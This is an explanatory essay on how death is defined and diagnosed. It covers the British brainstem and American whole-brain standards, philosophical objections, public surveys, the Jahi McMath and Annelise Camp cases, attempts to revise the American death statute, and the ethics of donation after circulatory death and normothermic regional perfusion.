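British doctors avoided the problem because their standard does not require every function of the brain to stop. The medical royal colleges recognised brainstem death in 1976. Under this standard, a patient is dead after irreversibly losing the capacity both to be conscious and to breathe. Both depend on the brainstem, which the neurologist Christopher Pallis, the standard's best-known defender, called "the critical system of the critical system". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the clinical tests are the same as those for whole-brain death. British doctors therefore test directly for what their standard requires, while American doctors must infer from the same examination that the rest of the brain has stopped too.

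The British standard also carries a risk that a patient with some flickering awareness could be declared dead, because an unusual injury could destroy everything in the brainstem that a doctor can test but spare enough of its arousal system. The standard's defenders answer that the diagnosis begins with evidence of an injury severe enough to explain the patient's condition, and that such an injury normally affects the upper brain too. Bernat finds that the two standards disagree in relatively few cases, mostly after catastrophic damage to the brainstem that leaves the upper brain intact. But the President's Council considered the British standard clinically dangerous because it makes scans and other confirmatory tests seem unnecessary.

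In 2023 the American Academy of Neurology issued a guideline that instructs doctors to find "no evidence of function of the brain as a whole" and to be sure that this state is permanent. The earlier wording was "the entire brain". A brain can stop functioning as a whole while one of its parts still works, just as some tissues can outlive the organism. The new wording therefore fits a patient whose hypothalamus still regulates the body's water, and it brings the American standard closer to the British one without changing which patients doctors declare dead in practice. Bernat says the underlying criterion is still at an early stage of refinement. It probably requires the loss of all major brain functions and allows minor ones to continue, but defining "major" requires an account of what death is.

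### New reasons for the same diagnosis

The President's Council on Bioethics set out two responses to Shewmon's findings. The more cautious one followed Hans Jonas in holding that if there are good grounds for doubting that a patient is dead, others must treat her as alive. Gómez-Lobo was provisionally inclined to this view. According to the Council's summary of its report, the prevailing opinion was that brain death remained biologically and philosophically defensible. The Council kept the diagnosis, renamed it "total brain failure" and, as McGovern observes in *Brain Death and the US President's Council on Bioethics*, gave it a very different rationale.

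The new rationale starts from the fact that an organism, unlike a stone, must work to continue existing, because it has to keep taking in air and food from its surroundings. The Council called this the organism's vital work and divided it into three capacities, which are being open to its surroundings, acting on them to get what it needs, and feeling the need that drives it to act. Breathing shows all three, because the body senses that it needs air and moves its chest to draw it in. When a ventilator pushes air into a brain-dead body, the body makes no such effort. Consciousness also shows that the organism is engaged with the world. By this reasoning, a patient is alive if she is conscious or breathes unaided, and dead if she has irreversibly lost both capacities, even if her wounds still heal.

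Miller and the physician Robert Truog called this a non sequitur. A paralysed person who cannot breathe is alive, and so is a vegetative patient who has lost awareness, so they saw no reason why losing both capacities should be death. *A New Defense of Brain Death as the Death of the Human Organism* (McGee, Gardiner and Jansen, 2023) replies that medicine often defines a condition by a combination of features, none of which is enough by itself. Doctors diagnose sepsis, for example, only when an infection and organ dysfunction occur together. This answers the logical objection, but it does not explain why breathing and consciousness should matter more than growth, wound healing and temperature regulation.

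McGee and colleagues tried to explain why breathing should matter apart from consciousness, and concluded that they could not. Some ventilators already respond to rising carbon dioxide, and a future implant might detect it and trigger the diaphragm. If the drive to breathe is only this reflex, a machine can replace it much as dialysis replaces a kidney. No machine can replace the feeling of needing air, but that feeling is a form of consciousness, and the Council had said that the need did not have to be consciously felt. If McGee and colleagues are right, the Council's two criteria reduce to one, and breathing matters mainly as a sign that some very simple consciousness may remain.

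*The End of a Human Organism as a Self-Moving Whole* defends the Council's criteria differently, by treating an organism as something that moves itself towards its own ends. On this view, breathing matters even in a patient who feels nothing. But these concepts are older than modern physiology, and a biologist who doesn't already accept them has little reason to prefer them to Shewmon's list.

A rival biological account, from the physician Daniel Sulmasy and his colleague Christopher DeCock, keeps the idea of integration but holds that a living body must integrate itself. In their view, self-integration comes in degrees, and below some threshold a body that depends on medical technology for its unity is no longer alive. It is hard to place the threshold so that it counts the right patients as dead. The boy with meningitis needed little more than a ventilator and tube feeding, and many conscious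 people with high spinal injuries need the same. Defenders can answer that a conscious patient still contributes to her own unity through her brain, but then the brain again seems to matter because of consciousness. The account also makes the hypothalamus harder to dismiss, since its regulation of the body's water is a clear case of self-integration. Sulmasy and DeCock therefore reject the view that loss of consciousness, breathing and brainstem reflexes is an adequate biological criterion of death.

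John Lizza (2018), in *Defining Death: Beyond Biology*, doubts that more physiology will settle whether a brain-dead body is integrated "as a whole". The answer depends on what kind of thing it is, and he thinks people's interests and values help determine how they classify it. Someone who regards a human being as an animal will look for the unity of an animal, while someone who regards her as a person will not accept a working liver and kidneys as enough to make her an integrated whole.

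Lizza is one of many philosophers who defend the higher-brain standard, on which a human being dies when the capacity for consciousness is irreversibly lost. Their main argument is that each of us is essentially a person, and a person cannot exist without the capacity for consciousness, so we cease to exist when we lose it, whatever happens to our bodies. Some of them think a person needs self-awareness and reason, while others require only the capacity for some experience. Lizza describes the ventilated body that remains as "a form of life created by medical technology".

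Shewmon's findings do not undermine this position, because it never depended on the claim that the body disintegrates after brain death. Its main difficulty is still that it implies vegetative patients are dead even though they breathe without help. The Council objected that, on this view, a human being dies twice, first as a person and later as an organism, whereas other living things die once.

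The higher-brain standard is also hard to apply, because doctors cannot reliably tell who has permanently lost consciousness. Estimates of how often the vegetative state is misdiagnosed range from about a third to 40 per cent. In 2006 researchers using brain scans found signs of awareness in a patient who had seemed vegetative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that no jurisdiction has adopted the standard and that no validated test for it exists. Better scanners might one day reduce the uncertainty about who is conscious, but people would still have to decide whether a permanently unconscious patient who is breathing counts as dead.

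The last option is to stop claiming that brain death is biological death. Truog and others hold that the tests identify a patient who is irreversibly unconscious and unable to breathe, and that this is enough for legal death but not for biological death. In a harsher version of this view, brain death is a legal fiction that lets doctors end treatment and remove organs. It differs from familiar legal fictions, such as counting a company as a person, if the families asked to donate do not know that it is a fiction. They might well answer differently if they were told that their relative was dead "for legal purposes."

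This view also deprives the dead donor rule of much of its meaning, because surgeons would then be taking hearts from living patients classified as legally dead. The Council considered an alternative in which the law would openly classify such patients as living but eligible to donate. It rejected this because doctors would be permitted to end one human life for the benefit of another, and because it expected pressure to include vegetative patients and infants born without most of the brain.

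### The triangle objection

In a personal statement printed with the Council's report, Gómez-Lobo raised a problem for every attempt to save brain death by adjusting the definition. Someone who redefines a triangle as a plane figure with four straight sides instead of three has learned nothing new about triangles and is now talking about a different shape. Similarly, Gómez-Lobo argued, if doctors change the definition of "death", the word will refer to a different event from the one everybody had been trying to identify.

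People accept the dead donor rule because they believe the dead cannot be killed. If "dead" comes to cover some living patients, surgeons can obey the rule and still kill those patients by removing their organs. Gómez-Lobo accepted that people could adopt a new criterion of death, but he compared a criterion to a sieve, which people can choose badly. If the holes are too large, sand comes through with the water, and a criterion of death is wrong if it lets through people who still show signs of life. He thought the cases of long survival suggested that the brain-death criterion did this.

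McGee and colleagues answer with a different triangle, a three-sided figure drawn on the surface of a ball. Its sides are not straight in the ordinary sense, and its angles add up to more than 180 degrees, so it is not a triangle by Euclid's definition. But it has enough in common with Euclid's triangles that mathematicians could reasonably extend the word to it. Although some redefinitions switch to a different concept, others extend the existing one to a case its first users had never considered.

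The first step in their argument for placing brain death in the second group is that these patients were originally neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. McGee and colleagues compare them with people who have blindsight, who sincerely report that they cannot see an object yet identify objects correctly in about 90 per cent of tests. These people meet one criterion for sight but not the other, and no further fact decides whether they can see. Similarly, a brain-dead patient's permanent loss of consciousness counts towards death, while the heartbeat and healing wounds count towards life.

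The second step is to decide which of these should prevail. McGee and colleagues choose consciousness, because people value it most in their own lives and nothing can replace it. Most people would accept a new liver to save their lives, but would doubt that they would survive the replacement of their brain.

This reply refutes the general claim that a new definition always changes the subject, but it is less successful as a defence of this particular redefinition. McGee and colleagues also compare the redefinition with that of gold, which people came to define by its atomic number after a discovery about what the metal was made of. Brain death seemed to have similar support in 1981, from the claim that the brain integrates the body, but McGee and colleagues concede that this claim has proved false. The redefinition now rests on a decision, and they accept that others could reasonably decide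 the opposite. They also admit that someone could use their argument to move the line further, to the higher-brain standard. They resist this partly because a vegetative patient may still feel thirst or breathlessness in the lower brain, which is a plausible but controversial hypothesis in neuroscience. A later finding could undermine this defence, as Shewmon's findings undermined the claim about integration.

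Critics such as Miller, Truog and Nair-Collins also reject the first step. They think a body that grows and fights infection is clearly alive, not a borderline case. The comparison with a triangle on a ball does not help here, because everyone can see how that triangle resembles a flat one and how it differs. With death, people disagree about which resemblances matter, and their duties to the patient depend on the answer.

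### Did the moral point survive?

The criterion stayed in use after the Commission's reason for it failed. One explanation is that people had rightly recognised something that the Commission explained poorly. The Council knew of no patient with total brain failure who had ever breathed unaided again or shown any sign of consciousness. If people mourn and stop treatment because someone will never come back, they had no reason to behave differently after Shewmon's findings. The theory about these patients' bodies was wrong, but the bedside tests still identified the patients they were meant to identify.

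The response to the hypothalamus problem fits this explanation less well. Once doctors knew that their tests did not establish the loss of all brain functions, they could have made the tests stricter, for example by requiring a scan that shows no blood flow inside the skull. Bernat expects leading neurologists to resist this, because they regard brain death as a bedside diagnosis and because there is little data on how accurate such scans are. He also expects the organ donation community to object, since stricter tests would mean fewer donors. When a committee considered revising the American statute, its members preferred to change the law to match accepted medical practice.

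Bernat notes that most neurologists who diagnose brain death are unaware of or unconcerned by the conceptual criticism. Shewmon, in *The Fundamental Concept of Death*, objects that the concept of death is highly relevant to their criteria and tests. For example, whether doctors should test the hypothalamus depends on what they think death is.

Ending treatment depends less on a theory of brain death than removing organs does. Like Jonas, the Council members who doubted brain death thought that doctors could end treatment without relying on it. But removing a beating heart requires a dead patient, so defenders have needed a new theory each time an old one failed. That does not make them insincere. Gómez-Lobo was willing to give up the criterion if it risked killing donors, and his colleague Gilbert Meilaender, who accepted the vital-work account, insisted that the need for organs must not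 influence the answer. Still, both the Council's new rationale and its repair by McGee and colleagues give consciousness a larger role than the Commission did in 1981. This suggests that much of the diagnosis's moral significance came from the permanent loss of consciousness from the beginning.

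## Families, voters and countries that did not accept brain death

If people accept brain death mainly because the patient will never be conscious again, most should be willing to call a brain-dead patient dead without knowing anything about integrated functioning. They might also say the same of other patients who seem unlikely to wake. Siminoff, Burant and Youngner (2004) found both in *Death and organ procurement*, for which they telephoned 1,351 randomly selected adults in Ohio and described three hypothetical patients. Of the respondents, 86.2 per cent said the brain-dead patient was dead, 57.2 per cent said this of the patient in a coma, and 34.1 per cent said it of the patient in a persistent vegetative state.

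The second figure casts doubt on whether the first shows that the 1981 statute succeeded. The law counts a patient in a coma as alive, and some comas end in recovery. People who called both patients dead were not applying the whole-brain criterion, and were probably responding to how hopeless each case sounded. Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*, which compared 45 surveys from several countries. In most of the surveys that covered brain death, about three quarters of respondents accepted it as the death of the person. But when people thought about organ donation, they worried more often about the patient's prognosis than about whether death was certain.

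Only a third of the Ohio respondents knew that a brain-dead person was legally dead, so many must have called the patient dead while thinking the patient was legally alive. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Many people still misunderstand "brain death" and its relation to organ donation*, 28 per cent thought brain-dead patients could still hear, and nearly 60 per cent thought doctors switched off the ventilator before taking the organs. The last mistake matters for consent, because a relative who thinks surgeons wait for the heart to stop is agreeing to a different operation from the one they will perform.

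Respondents in Ohio also did not follow the dead donor rule consistently. A third were willing to donate the organs of at least one patient they had just classified as alive, although most people who considered a patient alive would not donate that patient's organs. *Abandoning the dead donor rule?* (Nair-Collins, Green and Sutin, 2015) found more support in a survey of 1,096 Americans. It described a donor in an irreversible coma who could not breathe unaided, and stated that removing the organs would cause the donor's death. Seventy-one per cent thought such a donation should be legal. The wording may explain much of the difference, since it is easier to let a stranger consent to a fatal donation than to give away the organs of someone you believe is alive. Still, lawmakers may have more room to permit donation without calling the donor dead than they have usually assumed.

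### Ignorance and disagreement

When a family rejects a diagnosis of brain death, doctors often explain it again. This helps only if the family has misunderstood something. Skowronski and colleagues complain that many surveys assume that people who doubt brain death simply lack knowledge. Morrison and Kirschen distinguish families' informational reasons for objecting from emotional ones, which may fade with time, and from principled ones, which neither time nor teaching is likely to change.

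Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, tried to make sure people understood brain death before asking for their opinions. In late 2023 they showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video about it and then tested them on five basic facts. The average score was 88 per cent. Participants next read about C.H., an unconscious patient who could not breathe unaided and had no brainstem reflexes. A neurologist had declared C.H. brain-dead, but the family said C.H. would not be dead until the heart stopped.

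Although 81.1 per cent of participants knew that C.H. was dead under American law, 41.9 per cent of all participants thought the hospital should have to continue treatment, including about a third of those who knew C.H. was legally dead. If the heart stopped, 47.2 per cent wanted the staff to attempt resuscitation at the family's request.

Some of these four in ten Americans may accept that C.H. is dead and still want the hospital to respect a family that disagrees. What people would want for themselves is a better guide to how many reject brain death. Only 24.4 per cent would want further treatment for themselves, and 27.3 per cent would want it for a relative. Some of these answers also reflect confusion. After watching the video, 12.5 per cent of participants still thought a brain-dead person could recover, and about a third of those who wanted treatment for C.H. did not choose a ventilator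 or anything else that would keep the heart beating. The share with a principled objection is therefore probably well below a quarter, at least in this sample, which came from a commercial panel of paid volunteers.

But some people clearly know the facts and disagree. In Ludka and colleagues' survey, religious groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, although Muslims, the group most in favour of continued treatment, numbered only 36. *Death pluralism* (Díaz-Cobacho, Molina-Pérez and Rodríguez-Arias, 2023) reports better evidence from a survey of rabbis. It found that 97 per cent knew that medicine and law treat brain death as equivalent to death after the heart stops, but one in four did not believe the two are equivalent. Some specialists disagree too. When researchers asked American neurologists about a brain-dead patient whose family had insisted on eight months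 of support, 16 per cent said the patient had not been dead during that time.

Neiders and Dranseika (2020), in *Minds, brains, and hearts*, let people choose their own criterion for death. Most were split among loss of the whole brain, loss of the higher brain, and loss of heartbeat and breathing. Participants also tended to accept a less restrictive criterion for themselves than for their closest relatives. A definition of death should apply equally to a mother and her son. A man who would let doctors declare him dead once he permanently loses consciousness, but wants them to wait until his mother's heart stops, is also considering how careful to be with her and how ready he is to let her go.

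### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath had surgery at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, to treat sleep apnoea. Afterwards she bled heavily and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but three days after the operation they declared her brain-dead. Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, would not accept that a warm child with a heartbeat was dead, and went to court. An independent neurologist confirmed the diagnosis. The judge ruled that Jahi was legally dead, but ordered the hospital to leave the ventilator on for a short time while the family looked for somewhere to take her.

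In January 2014, after the coroner had issued a death certificate, her family moved her to New Jersey, where state law allowed them to reject brain death on religious grounds. Doctors there gave her a permanent breathing tube and a feeding tube, and the family later looked after her in an apartment. She grew and went through puberty. In June 2018 her heart stopped, and New Jersey doctors declared her dead a second time.

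The 1981 statute was meant to prevent a patient from being legally dead in one state and alive in another. But for more than four years, Jahi McMath was legally dead in California, where her doctors had no duty to treat her, and legally alive in New Jersey, where doctors were treating her.

Experts disagreed about what the case showed. Shewmon studied videos of her and concluded that she sometimes responded to requests to move and therefore no longer met the criteria for brain death. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues use the case to illustrate a dispute about tests rather than the definition of death, because some experts thought the examination had been inadequate. If the diagnosis was wrong, the case tells us little about whether brain death is death. If it was correct, she was another patient whose body kept functioning for years without the brain. Nobody repeated the full examination to settle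 the matter.

Her case also fits poorly into Morrison and Kirschen's three kinds of objection. The family was Black, and Ludka and colleagues note that commentators have used the case to show how mistrust of the medical system affects decisions at the end of life. In their own survey, Black participants supported continued treatment more strongly than white participants did, but the researchers did not ask why. A mother who suspects that the hospital harmed her daughter and now wants to be rid of her may understand brain death and have no religious objection to it, but still doubt the people making the diagnosis. An independent examination might address that doubt, but a better leaflet or a religious exemption would not.

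### The same patient under different laws

In most American states, a patient who meets the brain criterion is legally dead whatever the family believes, and the hospital may withdraw support. California and New York require hospitals to make a reasonable accommodation, which gives the family some time before staff switch off the ventilator. Illinois requires hospitals to have policies that let staff consider a patient's religious beliefs when they record the time of death. In New Jersey, if the patient's religion rejects brain death, doctors can't declare death until the heart stops. They must continue support until then, and insurers must keep paying. Israel lets relatives veto the diagnosis on religious grounds.

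In Japan, someone who has never considered how their death should be determined usually still counts as alive after losing all brain function, whereas in New Jersey they would count as dead. Under Japan's 1997 transplant law, doctors use the brain criterion to declare death when the patient is to become an organ donor. They treat other patients in the same condition as alive until the heart stops. Díaz-Cobacho and colleagues describe this as a system in which individuals, in agreement with their families, choose which criterion applies to them.

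The President's Commission had rejected this approach in 1981 because it wanted one definition of death for every purpose. But the Japanese rule is openly meant for transplantation. It does not require anyone to believe that every patient without brain function is dead, and surgeons take organs only from people who were willing to have the brain criterion applied. Its weakness is that consent to donation does not change anything in the patient's body. If death is a biological event, two patients with identical injuries are either both dead or both alive, so the rule makes sense only if the law is deciding how to treat people without deciding when they die.

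### Letting people choose

Veatch and Ross's proposal goes further by letting individuals choose among the whole-brain, circulatory and higher-brain standards. Its main argument is that people disagree about what a human being is, and no scan can settle the disagreement, so a state that imposes one answer is taking sides. This argument became stronger when defenders of brain death stopped claiming that the brain integrates the body and began to describe the diagnosis as a reasonable decision, because it is harder to overrule a family for deciding differently than for getting the physiology wrong.

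On this reasoning, New Jersey's exemption is too narrow because it covers an Orthodox Jew who believes that life continues as long as the heart beats, but not an atheist who reached the same conclusion by reading Shewmon.

Critics usually begin with the harm to other patients. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, argues in WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) that intensive care units would fill with patients who have no chance of recovery, while others who might recover waited for a bed. He also fears that fewer organs would become available. The size of the problem depends on how many families object and how long the bodies last, and surveys of hypothetical choices predict neither very well. In Ludka and colleagues' survey, 71.6 per cent of participants thought the family should pay for continued treatment. Intensive care is so expensive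 that, under such a rule, only wealthy families would have a real choice.

A right to continued support also has little effect unless someone defines what support includes. About a third of Ludka and colleagues' participants would offer food and fluids to a brain-dead patient whose family objected. Among American neurologists, 4 per cent would start feeding such a patient in states without an accommodation rule, and 7 per cent in states that have one. A hospital could leave the ventilator on, as the family wished, and still let the body fail for lack of nutrition.

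It is also unclear who should choose. Neiders and Dranseika's participants wanted stricter criteria for their relatives than for themselves, so families may ask for treatment that the patient would have refused. A written declaration could solve this for adults, but not for a child of two or thirteen. The choice would also affect other people. If someone is attacked and loses all brain function, the date of death could depend on the victim's religion, and so could inheritance and perhaps the charge against the attacker. Lawmakers can write special rules for such cases, but each rule makes another duty depend on something other than whether the person is dead, so people would learn less about their duties from hearing that someone had died.

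Supporters of choice also tend not to accept everything their argument implies. If reasonable disagreement justifies letting people choose a later definition of death, it seems to justify letting them choose an earlier one, such as entering a permanent vegetative state. Veatch and Ross accept this. Most existing exemptions, and the clause that Ludka and colleagues studied, allow only the later definition, under which death comes when the heart stops. This limit makes them easier to defend politically, since nobody fears that doctors will bury a breathing patient, but it reflects caution about mistakes and has little to do with respect for every reasonable view.

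### The attempt to rewrite the statute

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, the national body that helped draft the Uniform Determination of Death Act, appointed a committee to revise it. According to *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022), the committee had to decide whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible", whether a working hypothalamus counts among "all functions of the entire brain", and which medical standards the law accepts. It also had to decide whether doctors need consent before determining death, and what should happen when a family objects to the brain criterion.

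By the summer of 2023 the committee was considering two versions of the definition. The first kept the 1981 wording, which required the entire brain to stop functioning. Because doctors did not test all of the brain's functions, families could go on arguing in court that a declaration was invalid. The second version required only permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. This matched the tests, but people who had accepted brain death because the whole brain was gone would be asked to accept it when part of the brain was still working.

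The proposed conscience clause, which would have let people opt out for religious or philosophical reasons, divided the organisations that wrote to the Commission. Ludka and colleagues report that the Catholic Medical Association and the Life Guardian Foundation supported it as a matter of religious freedom. The Terri Schiavo Life and Hope Network feared inaccurate diagnoses, and the Pacific Justice Institute wanted due process for those who speak for the patient. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons opposed the clause, as did hospital associations in Alabama, Arizona, Texas and Wisconsin. The Commission paused the work in autumn 2023 without a new text. Its leaders later wrote that the pause "allows democratic deliberation to continue".

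*The Enigma of Brain Death* argues that the commissioners could no longer agree once they learned that the integration theory of 1981 was wrong. This only partly explains why agreement was possible in 1981 and not in 2023. Transplant surgeons and hospitals had practical reasons to oppose a conscience clause, whatever they thought about integration, and religious objections to brain death were already familiar at the hearings before 1981. The theory's failure mainly weakened the reply to those objections. The first drafters could tell a dissenting rabbi that brain death was the same event he had always called death, even though he would not have believed them. The drafters in 2023 had no such account that they all accepted.

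The 1981 Act therefore remained the model. If Anne Clinton is right, its vagueness had helped the first drafters agree. The revisers could not be vague in the same way, because they had set out to settle the points the first drafters had left unclear.

### A suit to prevent the test

In May 2026, relatives pulled two-year-old Annelise Camp unconscious from a hotel pool in Texas. Her heartbeat returned after an hour, but she depended on a ventilator. Three days later, doctors at Texas Children's Hospital said they had no treatment options left and advised testing her for brain death. Her parents went to court to stop the test.

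Unlike Jahi McMath's mother, who disputed a diagnosis of brain death after doctors had made it, the Camps wanted to prevent one, because Texas law allows a hospital to withdraw life support once a patient is declared brain-dead. Their daughter remained legally alive as long as nobody carried out the test. Texas hospitals do not need a family's consent to test for brain death, but apparently no Texas court had ruled on whether parents could refuse the test. The judge granted a temporary injunction.

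Annelise's parents told the court that the test conflicted with their religious beliefs, but they also wanted more time for her to recover and hoped to try hyperbaric oxygen or stem cell treatment. Her father said that her complexion and vital signs were improving. Someone who believes that life lasts as long as the heartbeat can object without expecting recovery. Someone who expects recovery may accept brain death in principle but think the doctors are giving up too soon, and a conscience clause would protect the religious objection but not this one.

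The hospital said it needed the brain-death test to decide on further care and had no imminent plans to end treatment. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Children's says team has 'exhausted all medically viable options'* (2026) reports that by early June the hospital had asked 24 others to take her. The number later rose to 36. Of these, 35 refused, and the last wanted the test done before it would consider a transfer. The injunction could stop one hospital from testing her, but other doctors still wanted to know whether she could recover before admitting her.

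The case divided opponents of abortion, as brain-death laws had before. Texas Right to Life worked with the Camps and argued that a patient is alive while the heart beats. John Seago, its president, called brain death a shortcut for depriving people of their rights. Another anti-abortion group, Texas Alliance for Life, defended the state's definition of death as sound medical science. Steve Toth, a state legislator who supported the family, said he would seek a law letting families contest the test, and that he ultimately wanted to abolish the diagnosis nationally.

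The Camps found a hospital in New Orleans that would take Annelise, and in July they wrote of encouraging signs. She later returned to a hospital in Texas. *Houston area girl at center of brain death testing debate has died* (Ma, 2026) reports that her breathing tube was removed on 3 August and that she died soon afterwards. Her parents did not say why it was removed. AP's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) quotes Texas Right to Life calling the injunction a "victory" that gave the family two extra months with her. Her death ended the lawsuit before any court made a final ruling on whether Texas parents can refuse the test.

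## Restarting circulation after a declaration of death

Families who reject brain death often say that life lasts until the heart stops. Surgeons can also take organs from patients declared dead after their hearts stopped, if they start within minutes. Doctors call this donation after circulatory death (DCD). DCD may not avoid the argument about the brain as fully as it seems to, because doctors can sometimes restart a heart that stopped five minutes ago, and in a newer version of the operation surgeons restore blood flow to much of the donor's body after another doctor has declared death.

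DCD accounted for 2 per cent of deceased donors in the United States in 2000 and 49 per cent in 2025, AP reported in February 2026. HealthDay's *Donation after circulatory death comprises about half of deceased donors* (2026) reports that the number of DCD donors rose from 118 to 8,129 over that period. Brain-dead donors also increased, from 5,849 to 8,416, so DCD accounted for about three quarters of the growth in deceased donors. Practice varies between the 55 regional organisations that recover organs. NYU Langone Health's *As the Donor Pool Grows & More Lifesaving Transplants Become Possible*, an account by the institution that led the study, reports that the DCD share ranges from 11 per cent in some regions to 73 per cent in others.

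### From the ventilator to the operation

The typical DCD donor depends on a ventilator and has an injury that nobody expects her to survive. Part of her brain still works, so doctors cannot declare her brain-dead, but her family decides to end life support. A conscious patient can make the same decision for himself, for example in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

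In August 2026, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, revised its rules for withdrawing life support before organ recovery. The text put to its board (OPTN, 2026) requires the hospital and the organisation recovering the organs to confirm at least every 12 hours that ending support is still appropriate, and once more in the two hours before it ends. Transplant surgeons must stay out of the room while hospital staff withdraw the ventilator. Nobody from the recovery team may direct the patient's palliative care or declare death.

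Without the ventilator, the patient breathes too weakly or not at all. Her blood loses oxygen, and eventually her heart stops. If this takes longer than about two hours, the organs are no longer usable, and the staff go on caring for her until she dies without donating.

If her pulse stops in time, everyone waits at least five minutes. A heart occasionally restarts by itself after a short pause (autoresuscitation), and the wait should rule this out. A member of the hospital team who has no part in the retrieval or transplant then declares death. The surgeons come in only after that. In the older form of the operation, they cool the organs and remove them as quickly as they can.

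This sequence protects the donor only if the decision to end life support was sound. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered the new rules after reviewing allegations that one recovery organisation had put patients at risk. HRSA found inconsistent assessments and confusion about who was responsible for what. Anyone involved, including a relative, can now call for a pause. In one of the network's training scenarios, a nurse calls for one because she suspects that anti-seizure drugs are hiding the patient's true condition. If she is right, the team has misjudged the patient's prognosis, which would be a mistake under any definition of death.

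### Irreversible or permanent

The Uniform Determination of Death Act requires an "irreversible" loss of circulation and breathing. Five minutes after the last pulse, it is doubtful that the loss is irreversible in the ordinary sense, because a resuscitation team might still reverse it. Surgeons even transplant hearts from DCD donors, and these hearts beat again in the recipients. This is arguably compatible with the Act, which concerns only the donor's own circulation. But a team could sometimes have restored that circulation too, if it had tried.

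Doctors have therefore come to read "irreversible" as "permanent", meaning that the circulation will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. The five-minute wait is evidence that it will not return by itself, and the decision not to resuscitate the patient ensures that nobody will try to restore it. OPTN's policy still defines DCD by "irreversible cessation", but the only purpose it gives for the wait is to exclude autoresuscitation. The network thus kept the statute's word but asks doctors to establish something weaker. The committee that tried to revise the Act had considered replacing the word in the Act itself.

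One argument for the weaker reading is that doctors have always declared death this way. A physician at a deathbed did not first try to revive the patient to prove that it was impossible. If the law demanded strict irreversibility, hospitals would have to attempt resuscitation on people who had refused it, or wait until it was certain to fail. A permanent loss of circulation also soon becomes irreversible, because a brain without blood is damaged beyond repair within minutes. And a family has the same reasons to begin mourning whether or not a machine could have restarted the heart.

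The objection is that permanence depends on what other people intend to do. Suppose that two patients lost their pulse five minutes ago and their bodies are in the same condition. Doctors are trying to resuscitate one of them, and the other has refused resuscitation. On the permanent reading, only the second patient is dead. If her daughter then persuades the staff to try after all, the declaration of death turns out to have been false, although nothing in the patient's body had changed. Someone who thinks of death as a biological event will find this hard to accept.

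At an ordinary deathbed, it matters little whether death means that circulation cannot restart or only that it will not, because nobody does anything in the next ten minutes that would harm a patient who was still alive. Organ retrieval would harm such a patient, so the distinction matters there. Even so, the second reading, known as the permanent reading, describes long-standing practice fairly well. It holds only if nobody restarts the circulation, and surgeons who follow it in ordinary donation after circulatory death (DCD) leave the circulation stopped.

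### Pumping blood to the organs but not the brain

Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) begins after the same wait and declaration. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a safety notice to hospitals and recovery organisations, describes two versions. In abdominal NRP, surgeons block the aorta, the main artery from the heart, near the diaphragm. Thoraco-abdominal NRP also supplies blood to the heart and lungs, so surgeons block the three arteries that branch off the top of the aorta towards the head and arms.

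As a second step, the notice recommends that surgeons cut each blocked vessel on the side nearer the head and leave the end open, so that any blood leaking past the blockage drains away before it reaches the brain. The team then starts a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs. In the thoraco-abdominal version, the heart may start beating again inside the donor's chest.

The organs deteriorate less, so surgeons can use some from older and sicker donors. To save time, some teams insert the tubes for the pump before the patient dies. The network's rules require specific consent for this, because the procedure can cause complications and the patient may not die in time to donate.

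NRP is a problem for both readings of the statute. If the loss of circulation must be irreversible, restoring circulation with a pump shows that the loss was reversible. The permanent reading was meant to avoid this difficulty, but it applies only if nobody will restore circulation, and in NRP surgeons do so within minutes. Lainie Friedman Ross, who with Veatch proposed letting people choose their own definition of death, makes this objection in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). She concludes that surgeons are taking organs from people who are "no longer dead".

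The American College of Physicians, a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, objected to NRP in 2021. In a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), the College argued that restoring circulation suggests the doctors who certified the loss of circulation as irreversible were mistaken. It added that the donor does end up dead by the brain criterion, but because of what the retrieving physicians did. The College therefore described NRP as "organ retrieval after cardiopulmonary arrest and the induction of brain death".

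The second point is more serious, because the dead donor rule also forbids causing death by taking organs. If the surgeons had started the pump without blocking blood flow to the brain, some brain functions might have returned. If the patient was not yet dead, the surgeons helped to kill her by blocking that flow.

Transplant surgeons reply that she was already dead, so neither the clamps nor the pump could have killed her. The Association of Organ Procurement Organizations takes the same position in *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), stressing that the treating team determines death independently and that NRP starts only afterwards. On this view, the pump preserves organs without resuscitating a person. Surgeons already keep livers and hearts working on machines outside the body, and nobody thinks this revives the donor. They can see NRP as the same treatment, started a little earlier,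 while the organs are still in the body.

The comparison works best for abdominal NRP, in which a machine pumps blood through a few organs while the heart and lungs remain still. It is less convincing when the donor's own heart is beating in her chest. The reply also assumes that the declaration was correct, which the College disputed.

Surgeons block the arteries to the donor's brain during NRP, and everyone involved treats blood getting through as a disaster. If the loss of circulation by itself had made her dead, blood reaching her brain should matter no more than blood reaching her liver. Defenders of NRP can explain the difference by saying that only the circulation to the brain must stop permanently. That position is coherent, but the American statute does not mention it. Surgeons rely on the statute's circulatory criterion while a pump is circulating the donor's blood, and nobody has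 carried out the examination that its brain criterion would require.

### The British answer

British doctors can take this position within their own rules. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' 2025 code of practice defines all death in terms of the brain, so the British brainstem standard also covers patients whose hearts have stopped. Stopped circulation counts as evidence of death because a brain without blood can no longer support consciousness or breathing.

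Under such a code, the donor in principle remains dead as long as her brain stays without circulation, even if blood flows through her liver or her heart beats. The apparent contradiction becomes a practical question about whether the surgeons have completely isolated the brain. Restoring blood flow to the brain would be so serious because it could undo the loss on which the declaration rests.

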